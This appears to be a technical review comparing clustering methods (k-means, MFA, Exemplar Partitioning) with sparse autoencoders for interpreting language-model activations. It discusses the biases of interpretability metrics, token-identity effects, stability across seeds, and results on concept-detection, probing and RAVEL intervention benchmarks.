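The researchers tested the two methods differently. For an SAE latent, they took an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs, and a language model decided whether it was relevant to the token. For an MFA centre, they generated a new description from texts that fit the region well. Graduate students judged the displacement without a description, by comparing the activation with its ten nearest neighbours inside the region and with the ten farthest points. The displacement counted as interpretable if the activation shared a clear concept with its neighbours that was weak or absent in the far group.

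This test is harder on the SAEs. A good latent fails if its description on the website is bad, while a displacement can pass even if nobody can put its meaning into words. The language model is also told to judge relevance to "this specific token", so a latent that tracks the paragraph's topic or prepares the next word might fail despite having a clear meaning. The language model's judgments agreed substantially with 100 human labels (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this only shows that people following the same rule would mostly agree with the model.

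The formula favours MFA as well, because when a centre passes, its whole length counts as interpretable. Every MFA centre includes a large component that is common to all activations at the layer and carries no information about the token. An SAE can store that component in its decoder offset, which the formula leaves out.

The fraction also doesn't account for what the reconstruction misses, and MFA usually misses more than an SAE. If the latents that capture this extra detail are hard to describe, they lower the SAE's score, but leaving the detail out doesn't lower MFA's.

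K-means would benefit even more. Its reconstruction of each activation has only one part, so the fraction would be 1 if the cluster's description fits the activation and 0 otherwise. A clustering with 64 broad groups such as "nouns" and "place names" could get a nearly perfect score while explaining much less of the variance than an SAE.

About 75% of the active SAE latents had no evident connection to the context, so anyone reading an activation gets a long list in which most entries don't seem to apply. A cluster gives one label that usually seems to apply, which is more convenient even though the label is incomplete.

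The annotators may also have overrated how interpretable the regions are. In a separate exercise, people and GPT-5-mini looked for a theme in sets of texts from one region, or from one end of a local direction. They rarely answered that there was no pattern, though they had that option. This may be because nearly every set had a pattern, or because people are good at finding themes even where none exist. The exercise included no random sets to show how often that would happen. For the local directions, the human annotators agreed only weakly on whether the pattern was one of meaning or form, with an average kappa of 0.29.

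### What a high score establishes

Much of an interpretability score can come from the text rather than the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. One kind of copy had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another had the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) but random weights everywhere else. A third had the model's own weights from before training.

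For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across layers. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Scores were at chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

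That control suggests that the scores can come from repeated words. A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still gives similar activations to repeated uses of a word, and an SAE can find those. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, while latents in the random ones mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, but the interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

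K-means should find repeated words in a random network just as easily, so its clusters would probably do well on the decoy test too. The forum post lists testing a randomised network as future work. This is probably the most useful check on its list, because if clusters from a randomised Qwen also scored about 97%, the score would mostly reflect the vocabulary of the Pile.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. Besides their SAE with near-random decoder directions, they trained one with a frozen random encoder. Chance then essentially determines what each latent responds to, and training can adjust only the latent's threshold and decoder direction. Even so, roughly 30% of these latents scored above 0.7 on a test where always giving the same answer would score 0.5. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to line up with something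 a person can name. K-means fits its centroids to the data, so it should beat this baseline easily, and a comparison would show by how much.

These scores are at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times with different random seeds on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

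A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to quality. Chanin also trained four close variants of one SAE design, three times each, and the test scores didn't clearly distinguish the variants. He checked some other benchmarks against artificial data with known answers, but he couldn't do that for this test because artificial data have no text for a language model to describe. Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

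### The missing score for k-means

Nobody seems to have published a standard automated interpretability score for plain k-means clusters. The decoy test uses its own procedure, and the interpretability fraction covers only MFA. The standard test would be easy to run on Heimersheim's clusters, but the result would need careful interpretation because the test is biased towards units that are rarely active.

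*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the details that matter here. Each passage in the test is 21 tokens long, and it counts as active if the latent exceeds a threshold on any of them. Ten of the fourteen passages are random, so some of those may be active by accident. If activity is spread evenly over the text, a judge who ignores the description and always answers "inactive" would get these scores:

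| Unit | Random passages that are active | Score for always answering "inactive" |
|---|---|---|
| One of 64 clusters | 28% | 51% |
| One of 16,384 clusters | 0.1% | 71% |
| One of 16,384 latents, L0 of 80 | 10% | 64% |

At the same dictionary size, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 7 points higher on the clusters than on the latents, more than four times the difference that Chanin considers reliable. Going from 64 clusters to 16,384 raises this judge's score by 20 points. Real activity comes in bursts, which should narrow these gaps, but experimenters should still report this baseline alongside the real judge's score. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, like that of Korznikov and colleagues, avoids the problem.

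*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already raised a concern about the use of top examples in an early version of the automated score, which mixed the strongest examples with random ones and so made active text easy to spot. The paper therefore also reports scores from random text alone, on which its SAE features kept their advantage over the baselines. It warns that random text puts sparse features at a disadvantage because they are seldom active in it. K-means clusters would be at the greatest disadvantage, since with 16,384 clusters the average cluster has one member in every 16,384 tokens. For clusters, sampling members at random from the whole cluster makes more sense than sampling the text at random.

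It would also help to know whether a cluster turns up again when the procedure is repeated, since nobody gains much from a careful description of an accident. K-means depends on its starting points, and the forum post leaves this question open too. Rumbelow has an answer for Exemplar Partitioning (EP), where the order of the text decides which activations become exemplars. She built dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five different orders and matched up their regions. A simple statistic from a single build predicted fairly well which regions would reappear:

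D = log₁₀(n·c²)

Here n is the number of activations in the region, and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a c of 0.7 has a D of 2.7, while a tighter region with 20 members and a c of 0.9 has a D of 1.2. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68. In the top fifth of regions by D, the matched means had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83, compared with 0.59–0.62 in the bottom fifth. Both n and c are easy to compute for k-means clusters, so an experimenter could test whether D also predicts stability there, and then score stable and unstable clusters separately.

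## Whether clusters track token identity and overlap with latents

The residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token, and each layer adds to it, so part of every activation depends only on the token. If that part is large, k-means may sort activations by token, and a reader would learn nothing from the cluster labels that wasn't already visible in the text. Such a clustering could still explain a good share of the variance, and it would score very well on interpretability tests because twenty uses of one word are easy to recognise as a group.

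The suspicion is that the token determines the cluster. If so, a table with one cluster number for each token in the vocabulary would reproduce every assignment without running the language model.

### Two tests of token identity

The entropy of the token given the cluster measures how mixed a cluster is. If p(t|c) is the share of cluster c's activations that come from token t, the entropy in bits is

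H(T|c) = −Σ p(t|c) log₂ p(t|c), summed over all tokens t

A cluster that holds only the word "in" has an entropy of 0, while one that holds ten equally common words, such as names of colours, has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

A table could reproduce both clusters perfectly by listing "in" under one number and the ten colours under the other, even though the second cluster seems more abstract. Conversely, three clusters that each hold only "in" all have a token entropy of 0, but if they separate different uses of the word, the token alone doesn't determine which cluster an activation belongs to. An experimenter should therefore also report the entropy of the cluster given the token, which is 0 when the token determines the cluster. For "in", it would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if the three clusters were equally common.

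Token entropy also depends on the number of clusters. With 64 clusters, the cluster index carries at most 6 bits, so if the tokens in a text have an entropy of 10 bits, at least 4 bits remain within clusters on average. With 2,048 clusters, the index could remove all 10. Cluster size matters too, since the token entropy of a cluster with six activations can't exceed 2.6 bits. Shuffling the tokens among clusters of the same sizes gives a baseline that accounts for both effects.

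The other test is to reconstruct each activation as the mean of all activations for its token at that layer, then compute the variance explained. Apart from sampling noise in the means, no reconstruction that depends only on the token can have a lower squared error, so if k-means explains more variance than the token means do, its clusters must contain some information about context.

If token identity accounts for 60% of the variance and context for the other 40%, a clustering that explains 70% must reflect context. A clustering that explains 55% may or may not reflect context, because it could fall below 60% by having too few centroids. The token means form a large dictionary, with about 50,000 entries for GPT-2 and 256,000 for Gemma-2, so k-means with fewer centroids can easily explain less variance than they do.

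Published work on k-means clusters doesn't seem to include tests of whether they track token identity or overlap with SAE latents. The available evidence comes from labelled regions, descriptions of a few clusters, and similar measurements on SAE latents.

### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions from their MFA models as narrow or broad, based on 25 texts that fit each region well. A narrow region centres on a specific word or pattern of words, such as "in" in varying contexts, and a broad one covers a theme, such as films or emotions. Three people also labelled 29 of the regions, and they agreed perfectly with one another and with GPT-5-mini.

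In both language models, the share of narrow regions grew with K. Gemma-2-2B shifted strongly towards narrow regions, while most regions in Llama-3.1-8B were still broad at K = 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. They suggest that differences in architecture, such as in normalisation and attention, may partly explain this.

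These labels don't show whether the token determines the region. A broad region for film genres might consist of words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", which a table could list as easily as the ten colours. The labels also describe only texts that fit a region well, so a region with one word at its core and a mixture further out could be mistaken for a narrow one.

A narrow region in an MFA can still represent context through its local directions. One region in Llama centres on the token "National". Moving an activation along one of its directions makes Llama more likely to produce words such as "Register" and "Historic". A second direction promotes "League" and "Football", and a third promotes "Commission" and "Congress". K-means has no local directions, so it would need several clusters for "National" to keep these differences. Local directions also represented meaning more often in MFAs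 with more regions. This makes sense because only the context can vary within a region that holds a single word.

K-means sometimes divides a word among clusters by context. Among the 2,048 clusters from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one holds "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical text, and a third "in" at the start of a sentence. All three came from the same one of the 64 coarsest clusters. Each must have a token entropy close to 0, but the token doesn't determine which of the three an activation belongs to.

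Common words are the most likely to split like this, since k-means places more centroids where there are more activations. If "in" made up 2% of the text and all clusters were the same size, it would fill about 40 of the 2,048 clusters. Rare words would have to share clusters with other words. A clustering could therefore separate the different contexts of a common word but only separate rare words by class. Three clusters are too few to tell how far this goes in practice, but it could be measured by computing the entropy of the cluster given the token, separately for each token.

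The usual labelling methods can hide splits among activations for the same word. Rumbelow gives the example of a grammatical role that always appears alongside a stronger feature for the word itself. A fine enough partition may separate the roles within each word, but people who label a region by what its members have in common will still name the word. Comparing each region with its nearest neighbours would reveal the difference in role.

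The clearest evidence that clusters can reflect context comes from an experiment that holds the token fixed. Rumbelow used Exemplar Partitioning (EP) to cluster activations from the last token of 2,352 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. All the prompts were in the model's chat format, which presumably ends each one with the same token, so token identity couldn't separate them. At the best layers of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 99% and 100% of the harmful prompts, respectively, fell in regions with no benign prompts. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain this result either, because K-means with 161 clusters on weighted counts of words and word pairs put only 27% of the harmful prompts in clusters with no benign ones. On ordinary text, where the tokens vary, differences between them may still dominate the clustering.

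### Latents that respond to single tokens

SAE latents may also track token identity. Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public SAE with about 25,000 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They ran the model on each vocabulary token alone, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and about 76% of the latents activated on at least one token. Across their experiments, they estimated that 35–45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The latents that didn't respond to any short sequence had more interesting meanings.

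They attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others in OpenWebText, so an SAE can greatly lower its average error by memorising the activations of the common ones. Consistent with this, the SAE reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. The imbalance should affect k-means too, because it also minimises squared error over the same kind of text.

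Dictionary size affects latents and regions similarly. Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes and found that each latent responded to fewer tokens in larger dictionaries. An SAE latent may therefore be as narrow as a narrow cluster, so narrowness is not a weakness specific to clustering.

Dooms and Wilhelm proposed taking token identity out of the SAE's task. Their tokenized SAE adds a learned vector v for the current token t to the usual reconstruction:

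x̂ = Dz + b + v_t

Each v_t starts as a scaled-down copy of the activation for the token on its own, and training then adjusts it. The vectors play a similar role to the token means, and the latents only have to represent what context adds. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, while using about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any isolated token.

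The researchers also scored 20 latents from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 3.0 for the tokenized version, though 20 latents is a small sample. However, the token vectors triple the size of the SAE. The same idea would work for clustering. Subtracting each token's mean activation before running k-means would force the clusters to reflect context.

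The *Tokenized SAEs* forum post reports that the last few tokens are enough to approximate an activation with low squared error, but replacing the activation with that approximation doesn't give a similar loss. Token identity can thus account for much of the variance while the later layers depend heavily on the rest. A clustering that mostly sorted activations by token would score reasonably well on variance explained but poorly on loss. EP had that pattern on Gemma-2-2B, although token identity is only one possible reason.

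Heap and colleagues measured each latent's token entropy on its strongest examples, weighting tokens by activation strength. In their control with random token vectors, token entropy was high at every layer, even though the latents could hardly have had a consistent meaning. A cluster of randomly picked activations would also have high entropy without having a consistent meaning. High entropy therefore suggests an abstract unit only if the unit's examples also share a recognisable theme. Low entropy is easier to interpret because it limits what the unit can be about.

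Nobody can yet say whether clusters or latents are more closely tied to tokens at the same dictionary size. A fair comparison would sample both by the same rule. A latent's strongest examples may well be purer than its weaker ones, so comparing only the strongest with all the members of a cluster would make the latent look more closely tied to tokens than it is.

### Layer and model size

Each layer can add context to the activation, so the token's share of it should shrink with depth. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rose with depth in trained models, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that latents in later layers responded more to pairs of tokens than to single ones.

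The token vectors also helped less in the later layers of Pythia-1.4B. The table gives the rise in the model's loss after splicing, as a share of the original loss, for SAEs with 50 active latents:

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK SAE | Tokenized SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the figures are provisional. On GPT-2 small, the benefit did not shrink between layers 5 and 11.

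Token identity remains prominent even late in the model. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations for 38,000 prompts with the activations for each prompt's last token alone, and found very high cosine similarity in every model and layer they tried. Some of that similarity must come from the large component that all activations at a layer share. But the last token was also very often the closest match in the vocabulary, which a shared component can't explain.

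EP gives weaker evidence about the effect of depth. Rumbelow built dictionaries from three kinds of text at layers 4, 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The number of regions grew from 58 to 73 to 89 for chat text but stayed almost flat for code, at 44, 42 and 42. A token's identity is the same at every layer, so context is a plausible cause of the growth. However, the distance threshold also changed from layer to layer, and each build stopped after a different amount of text.

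The effect of model size is even less certain. Heimersheim's commenter suggested that small models mostly track tokens, and the difference between Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B fits that. But these two models also differ in vocabulary, architecture and training data. Heap and colleagues stayed within the Pythia family, but they gave each SAE 64 latents per activation dimension, so the number of latents grew from about 33,000 for the smallest model to about 262,000 for the largest. Larger dictionaries have more token-specific latents, so these results don't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size. Running k-means with the same K for every Pythia model would separate them, and the models already share a vocabulary.

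### How far the two methods overlap

Rumbelow compared EP directions with the latents of a *Gemma Scope* SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has about 16,000 latents. She ranked 300,000 to 500,000 token activations by their similarity to each EP direction, and again by the strength of each latent, and kept up to 100 from each ranking. The overlap between two such sets A and B is

F1 = 2 × (number of activations in both) / (size of A + size of B)

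If both sets have 100 activations and share 30, the F1 is 0.30. Two random sets of 100 would almost never share even one. These are the results when the mean of each region supplies its direction:

| Regions | Average F1 with the best latent | Regions with a strong match (F1 above 0.5) | Latents with a strong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.34 | 20% | 39 (0.3%) |
| 325 | 0.32 | 13% | 36 (0.3%) |
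| 1,193 | 0.31 | 13% | 175 (1.1%) |
| 5,129 | 0.30 | 12% | 531 (3.3%) |
| 20,295 | 0.30 | 11% | 1,091 (6.7%) |

Using exemplars instead of means made little difference in the small dictionaries but lowered the average F1 in the largest to 0.25. The best single match had an F1 of 0.98, so the two methods occasionally find practically the same thing.

The percentages in the last column are low partly because the small dictionaries have few regions. Even if each of the 203 regions matched a different latent, they would cover only about 1.5% of the latents. The largest dictionary has more regions than the SAE has latents, so its percentage isn't limited in this way. About 2,200 of its regions have a strong match, but only 1,091 latents do, so on average at least two regions share each matched latent. Making the partition finer seems to produce near-duplicates of some directions as well as new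 ones.

This result does not mean that EP misses 93% of the concepts in the SAE, and Rumbelow warns against reading it that way. One reason is that the test compares only the top 100 activations in each ranking. Suppose a concept is present in 5,000 activations, and a region and a latent both detect it perfectly but rank those activations in unrelated orders. Their top 100s would share about two activations on average, for an F1 of 0.02.

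A partition can also represent a concept with many regions rather than one. In the attribute example, a "red" latent is active on 100 of the 1,000 combinations, while each of the 1,000 clusters holds one combination. The F1 between "red" and any red cluster is therefore 0.02, even when computed over all activations, although the cluster index always identifies the colour. Conversely, one broad region can cover what an SAE divides among many latents.

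The test also scores every activation against every EP direction, regardless of which region the activation belongs to. The results therefore apply only to the directions, and the overlap between the regions and the latents' activity could be higher or lower.

Some of the overlap may come from token identity. If a word occurs 90 times in the sample, a region and a latent that both respond only to that word will have nearly the same top 100, even if the two methods otherwise disagree. Strong matches would then be most common for single words of moderate frequency. An easy test would be to compute the token entropy of the matched pairs from the existing rankings.

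*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher match rate for a different kind of cluster. It grouped 780,000 tokens by how each attention head in Pythia-14M responds to a slight increase in the weight of that token in the training data. This produced 510 clusters, 259 of which (51%) matched an SAE latent from Pythia-70M. These are not clusters of activations, so the result is only weak evidence about k-means. The matching rule also differed, requiring a latent to be unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. The clustering method kept only well-separated groups, whereas EP assigns every activation to a region, including activations in crowded areas without clear boundaries.

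### Repeating the procedure with another seed

Low overlap between two methods is less surprising if each method's own results vary from run to run. K-means and EP depend on random choices, as does an SAE through its initial weights. Rerunning a method with a different random seed, the number that fixes these choices, shows which results depend on chance.

Rumbelow tested the stability of EP at three distance thresholds, which gave about 300, 1,200 and 4,900 regions on average. She matched the regions of each pair of dictionaries one to one so that their means were as similar as possible overall. Her statistic D separated regions whose matches averaged about 0.6 from those whose matches averaged about 0.8.

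Most of D's predictive power comes from the number of members in a region. That number alone had a rank correlation of 0.62–0.65 with stability, compared with 0.67–0.69 for D and 0.30–0.43 for the region's tightness alone. Regions for common kinds of activation are therefore the most likely to reappear. If many of those regions centre on common words, the most reproducible part of a clustering may also be the least informative.

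Regions whose exemplars lay close to their means were, if anything, slightly less stable. Rumbelow's explanation is that in an evenly filled area, any exemplar will sit near the middle of its own region, but the region's boundaries depend on the order of the text. We would expect this if parts of activation space form a continuum with no natural divisions.

A cosine similarity of 0.6 is hard to judge. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity near 0, but each region has hundreds or thousands of possible partners, and the pairing favours similar ones. A useful reference would be the similarity between each region and its closest neighbour in the same dictionary. If that is also 0.6, a match of 0.6 across seeds doesn't show that the region has reappeared. The averages also leave out regions without a partner, which probably makes the dictionaries look more stable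 than they are.

SAEs have the same problem. Rumbelow cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose. It found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. She sees D as an advantage of EP here. For k-means, the simplest check would be to run it several times on the same activations and compute the adjusted Rand index between the resulting partitions.

An experimenter could get a baseline for EP's F1 of 0.3 by training two SAEs that differ only in their seed and comparing their top 100 activations in the same way as Rumbelow compared EP with the SAE. If the two SAEs had an average F1 of 0.4, EP's 0.3 would be close to the highest score anyone could expect, whereas an average of 0.9 would mean that EP's directions are mostly different from the SAE's.

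## Detecting and changing known concepts

Reconstruction scores depend on how much variance a dictionary captures, but the concept a researcher cares about may account for very little of the variance. In the attribute example, the hundred clusters that explain 93% of the variance don't separate nouns from verbs, while ten clusters based on grammatical role alone would identify every noun but explain just 7%.

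Karvonen and colleagues found similarly that real SAEs with better reconstruction didn't always do better on concept tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but did best on several tests with labelled concepts. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered but made most designs worse at separating concepts. They suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts among too many latents. Finer clusterings should have the same problem, for example by spreading "red" over ten clusters.

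Labels let researchers test how well a method detects a known concept in a text and how well it changes that concept inside the model. Nobody seems to have published either test for plain k-means. The closest evidence comes from EP, a related one-pass clustering method, and from the region centres of MFA, another related method.

### One region for each of 500 concepts

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes a detection test with 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". The concepts come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half the texts in each set contain the concept. A detector gives every text a number, and its score is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher number than a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

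Rumbelow ran this test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. For a given region, each text's number is the highest cosine similarity between the region's direction and any of the text's token activations. She computed the training AUROC of every region for every concept, kept the best region, and scored only that region on the test texts. AxBench has a baseline that picks SAE latents by the same rule. These are the main results, with the mean of each EP region as its direction:

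| Detector | Dictionary size | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | – | Train a direction | 0.965 |
| Difference in means, or a linear probe | – | Fit a direction | 0.946 |
| EP | 5,796 | Choose a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | – | Train a classifier | 0.931 |
| EP | 18,674 | Choose a region | 0.930 |
| SAE latents | 16,384 | Choose a latent | 0.911 |
| EP | 226 | Choose a region | 0.889 |
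| SAE latents, already paired with concepts | 16,384 | None | 0.755 |

EP is best compared with the SAE score of 0.911, which comes from using labels to search for a better latent. The SAE score of 0.755 comes from the latents whose descriptions supplied the concepts, without that search. Searching closes 86% of the gap between 0.755 and EP's best score, so most of the gap comes from using labels.

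EP's remaining lead of 0.026 is less secure than it looks. Rumbelow tried five dictionary sizes with two kinds of direction, and 0.937 is the best of those ten results on the test texts. A dictionary of 2,037 regions scored slightly lower than one of 686 (0.915 against 0.919), so scores don't rise steadily with size. At nearly the same size as the SAE, EP leads by 0.019. When the directions came from single exemplars, only the largest dictionary beat the SAE, with 0.914. The SAE also learned from text like Gemma's own training data, while EP used the public Pile, though only about a thousandth as many tokens.

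Even so, a dictionary from a single pass of clustering picks out these concepts at least about as well as a trained SAE. This is probably true of k-means too, because its directions have a similar form. The direction of an EP region is roughly the average of one group of activations minus the overall average, and a k-means direction can be computed the same way, as a centroid minus the overall mean. Both have nearly the same form as the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, except that difference-in-means uses labels to define the group instead of finding it by clustering.

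The bag-of-words result limits what the test can show. That classifier uses only the words in a text, not the language model's activations, and it comes within 0.006 of EP's best score. Regions that mostly tracked token identity could therefore score well on this test.

### Similarity to a region is not a cluster label

EP's detector measures how close each activation is to the chosen direction, even when the activation belongs to another region, instead of using a one-hot code. It is in effect a linear probe whose direction comes from clustering, so its results are little evidence of how much information the cluster labels contain.

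A detector based on labels would check only whether any token in the text falls in the chosen region. If that happens in a share h of the texts with the concept and a share f of those without it, then, counting ties as half,

AUROC = (1 + h − f)/2

A region that appeared in 90% of the texts with the concept and 3% of the others would score 0.935. That score is hard for a single cluster to reach, especially when a fine partition splits the concept among several clusters. Rumbelow doesn't report AxBench scores for labels alone.

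SAE latents may produce the same ties. Suppose a latent is zero on every text without the concept and on a fifth of the texts with it. If the detector uses the latent's activation, all these texts tie and the AUROC is 0.90, however well the latent's direction would have ranked them. Part of EP's lead could come from this difference in scoring. Scoring the SAE by cosine similarity to its decoder directions would remove that difference.

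The result also doesn't show which dictionary describes the model more accurately. At layer 12, few EP directions closely matched an SAE latent in their top activations, yet at layer 20 both dictionaries contain good detectors for most of the 500 concepts. Quite different dictionaries can both succeed when there are thousands of directions to choose from and 144 labelled texts to guide the choice.

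### Classifying texts from their cluster labels

Rumbelow's probing experiment tests region membership alone. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from the sparse probing part of SAEBench, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers must recognise professions from biographies, product categories and sentiment from reviews, the topics of news articles, and natural and programming languages. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The EP classifier's input is the share of a text's tokens in each region, while the raw-activation classifier used for comparison takes the average activation over the text.

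SAEBench trains one classifier on all the coordinates and others on only the one, two or five whose averages differ most between the two classes. With 203 regions and exemplar assignment, the accuracies were:

| Coordinates used | EP regions | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.780 |
| All | 0.786 | 0.959 |

Larger dictionaries narrow the gap on the last row. EP reaches 82% of the full classifier's accuracy with 203 regions, 85% with 1,193, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295. With the largest dictionary, the classifier on cluster labels has an accuracy of about 0.87, so it gets about 13% of texts wrong, compared with 4% for the one on raw activations. If guessing would be right half the time, EP keeps about 80% of the full classifier's improvement over guessing.

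Some of the remaining gap may come from the classifier having too little training data. At 128 tokens each, its 4,000 training texts contain at most 512,000 tokens, an average of about 25 for each of the 20,295 regions. Many regions must be too rare for the classifier to learn what they indicate, so more labelled texts might raise the score without any change to the clustering.

A classifier can also do well on these tasks from words alone, since vocabulary reveals a lot about a text's language or topic. Karvonen and colleagues got 94% accuracy by probing the residual stream of Pythia-1B, and 84% with a copy that had random weights, whose activations reflect little beyond the tokens in the text. The 84% is a rough estimate of how well words alone can do. EP's 87% on Gemma is not much higher, although the two models aren't directly comparable. A direct check would be to replace each region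 label with the token itself and train the same classifier.

The comparison with SAEs is clearest for a single coordinate, because Karvonen and colleagues used the same tasks, model and layer. They plot the SAE scores instead of listing them, but report that every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 they got from raw activation dimensions. EP's best region scored 0.641, or 0.653 when activations were assigned to the region with the nearest mean. Increasing the number of regions to 5,129 raised the score only to 0.661. An SAE latent therefore isolates these concepts better than an EP region does, which is the opposite of the AxBench result.

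The two experiments differ in several ways, but the reversal is likely due in part to using labels instead of similarities. The tasks also suit clusters less well, because a text's sentiment or its author's profession affects many different words, and a clustering that sorts tokens mainly by other properties will scatter that effect over many regions. This fits the table, where EP falls further behind the raw activation as the number of coordinates grows from one to five. SAEs instead gain on a PCA baseline over the same range.

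### Changing one attribute of a city

Detection requires only that a direction correlate with a concept. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model and leave related facts unchanged. While the model processes a prompt about Paris, the experimenter uses a learned mask to select latents and replaces their values with those for "Tokyo". If the target is the country, the model should now output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the target changes, the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two.

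Rumbelow ran SAEBench's version of the test with 203 EP regions and kept a strength, as in her loss tests. EP scored 0.05–0.06 on cause and 0.49–0.53 on isolation, for an average of 0.28–0.29. An intervention with no effect should score 0 on cause and close to 1 on isolation, for an average of about 0.5, so EP did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

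A code with one active region can hardly do better. If Paris and Tokyo fall in the same region, which is plausible when 203 regions have to cover all kinds of text, transferring the code changes only the strength. If they fall in different regions, country, language and continent all change together. Reconstruction error probably also lowers the isolation score, because SAEBench doesn't add the error back in this test.

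Shafran and colleagues got much better results with MFA on another version of RAVEL. They also used a multiple-choice task about an internal pointer, the variable that records the position of the correct answer in the list. The aim there is to change the model's choice by changing the pointer. For both tasks, a learned mask again selects which parts of the code to swap. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) for reference:

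| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
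| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAE in every row, but it had a large advantage. Shafran and colleagues trained new, small MFAs on the benchmark's training prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best settings. They compared these with general-purpose SAEs. When a clustering is fitted only to prompts about cities, every region can capture differences between cities. This may explain much of the contrast with EP, which has 203 regions for all text.

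Low scores in the table are also less impressive than they seem. In the last layers of Llama, the SAE's scores barely change from layer to layer, staying at about 62% for continent, 56% for language and 50% for country, which are probably the scores for an intervention with no effect. If so, MFA's 62.8% for country is a gain of only 12 or 13 points.

### Information inside the clusters

Shafran and colleagues then restricted the mask to the centroids, so that it could no longer swap an activation's position within its region. On Gemma-2-2B, the RAVEL scores changed by no more than about a point, to 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 80% to 39%.

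The region an activation belongs to thus carries as much usable information about a city's continent as the full MFA code does. For the pointer, however, the full MFA scores between 36% and 47% at layers 0 to 16 of Gemma, then jumps to 80% at layer 17, while the best score with centroids alone is no better than the full model's in those earlier layers. The centroids therefore seem to contain almost no information about the pointer, which must vary within regions instead.

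One would expect this loss if prompts with similar wording but different correct positions share a cluster. Plain k-means might do somewhat better. MFA can learn to represent the pointer in its local directions, so its centroids don't need to represent it. K-means has no local directions, and with enough clusters it might split the prompts by position. Testing this would require fitting a new clustering, because the centroids of a trained MFA were fitted together with its local directions.

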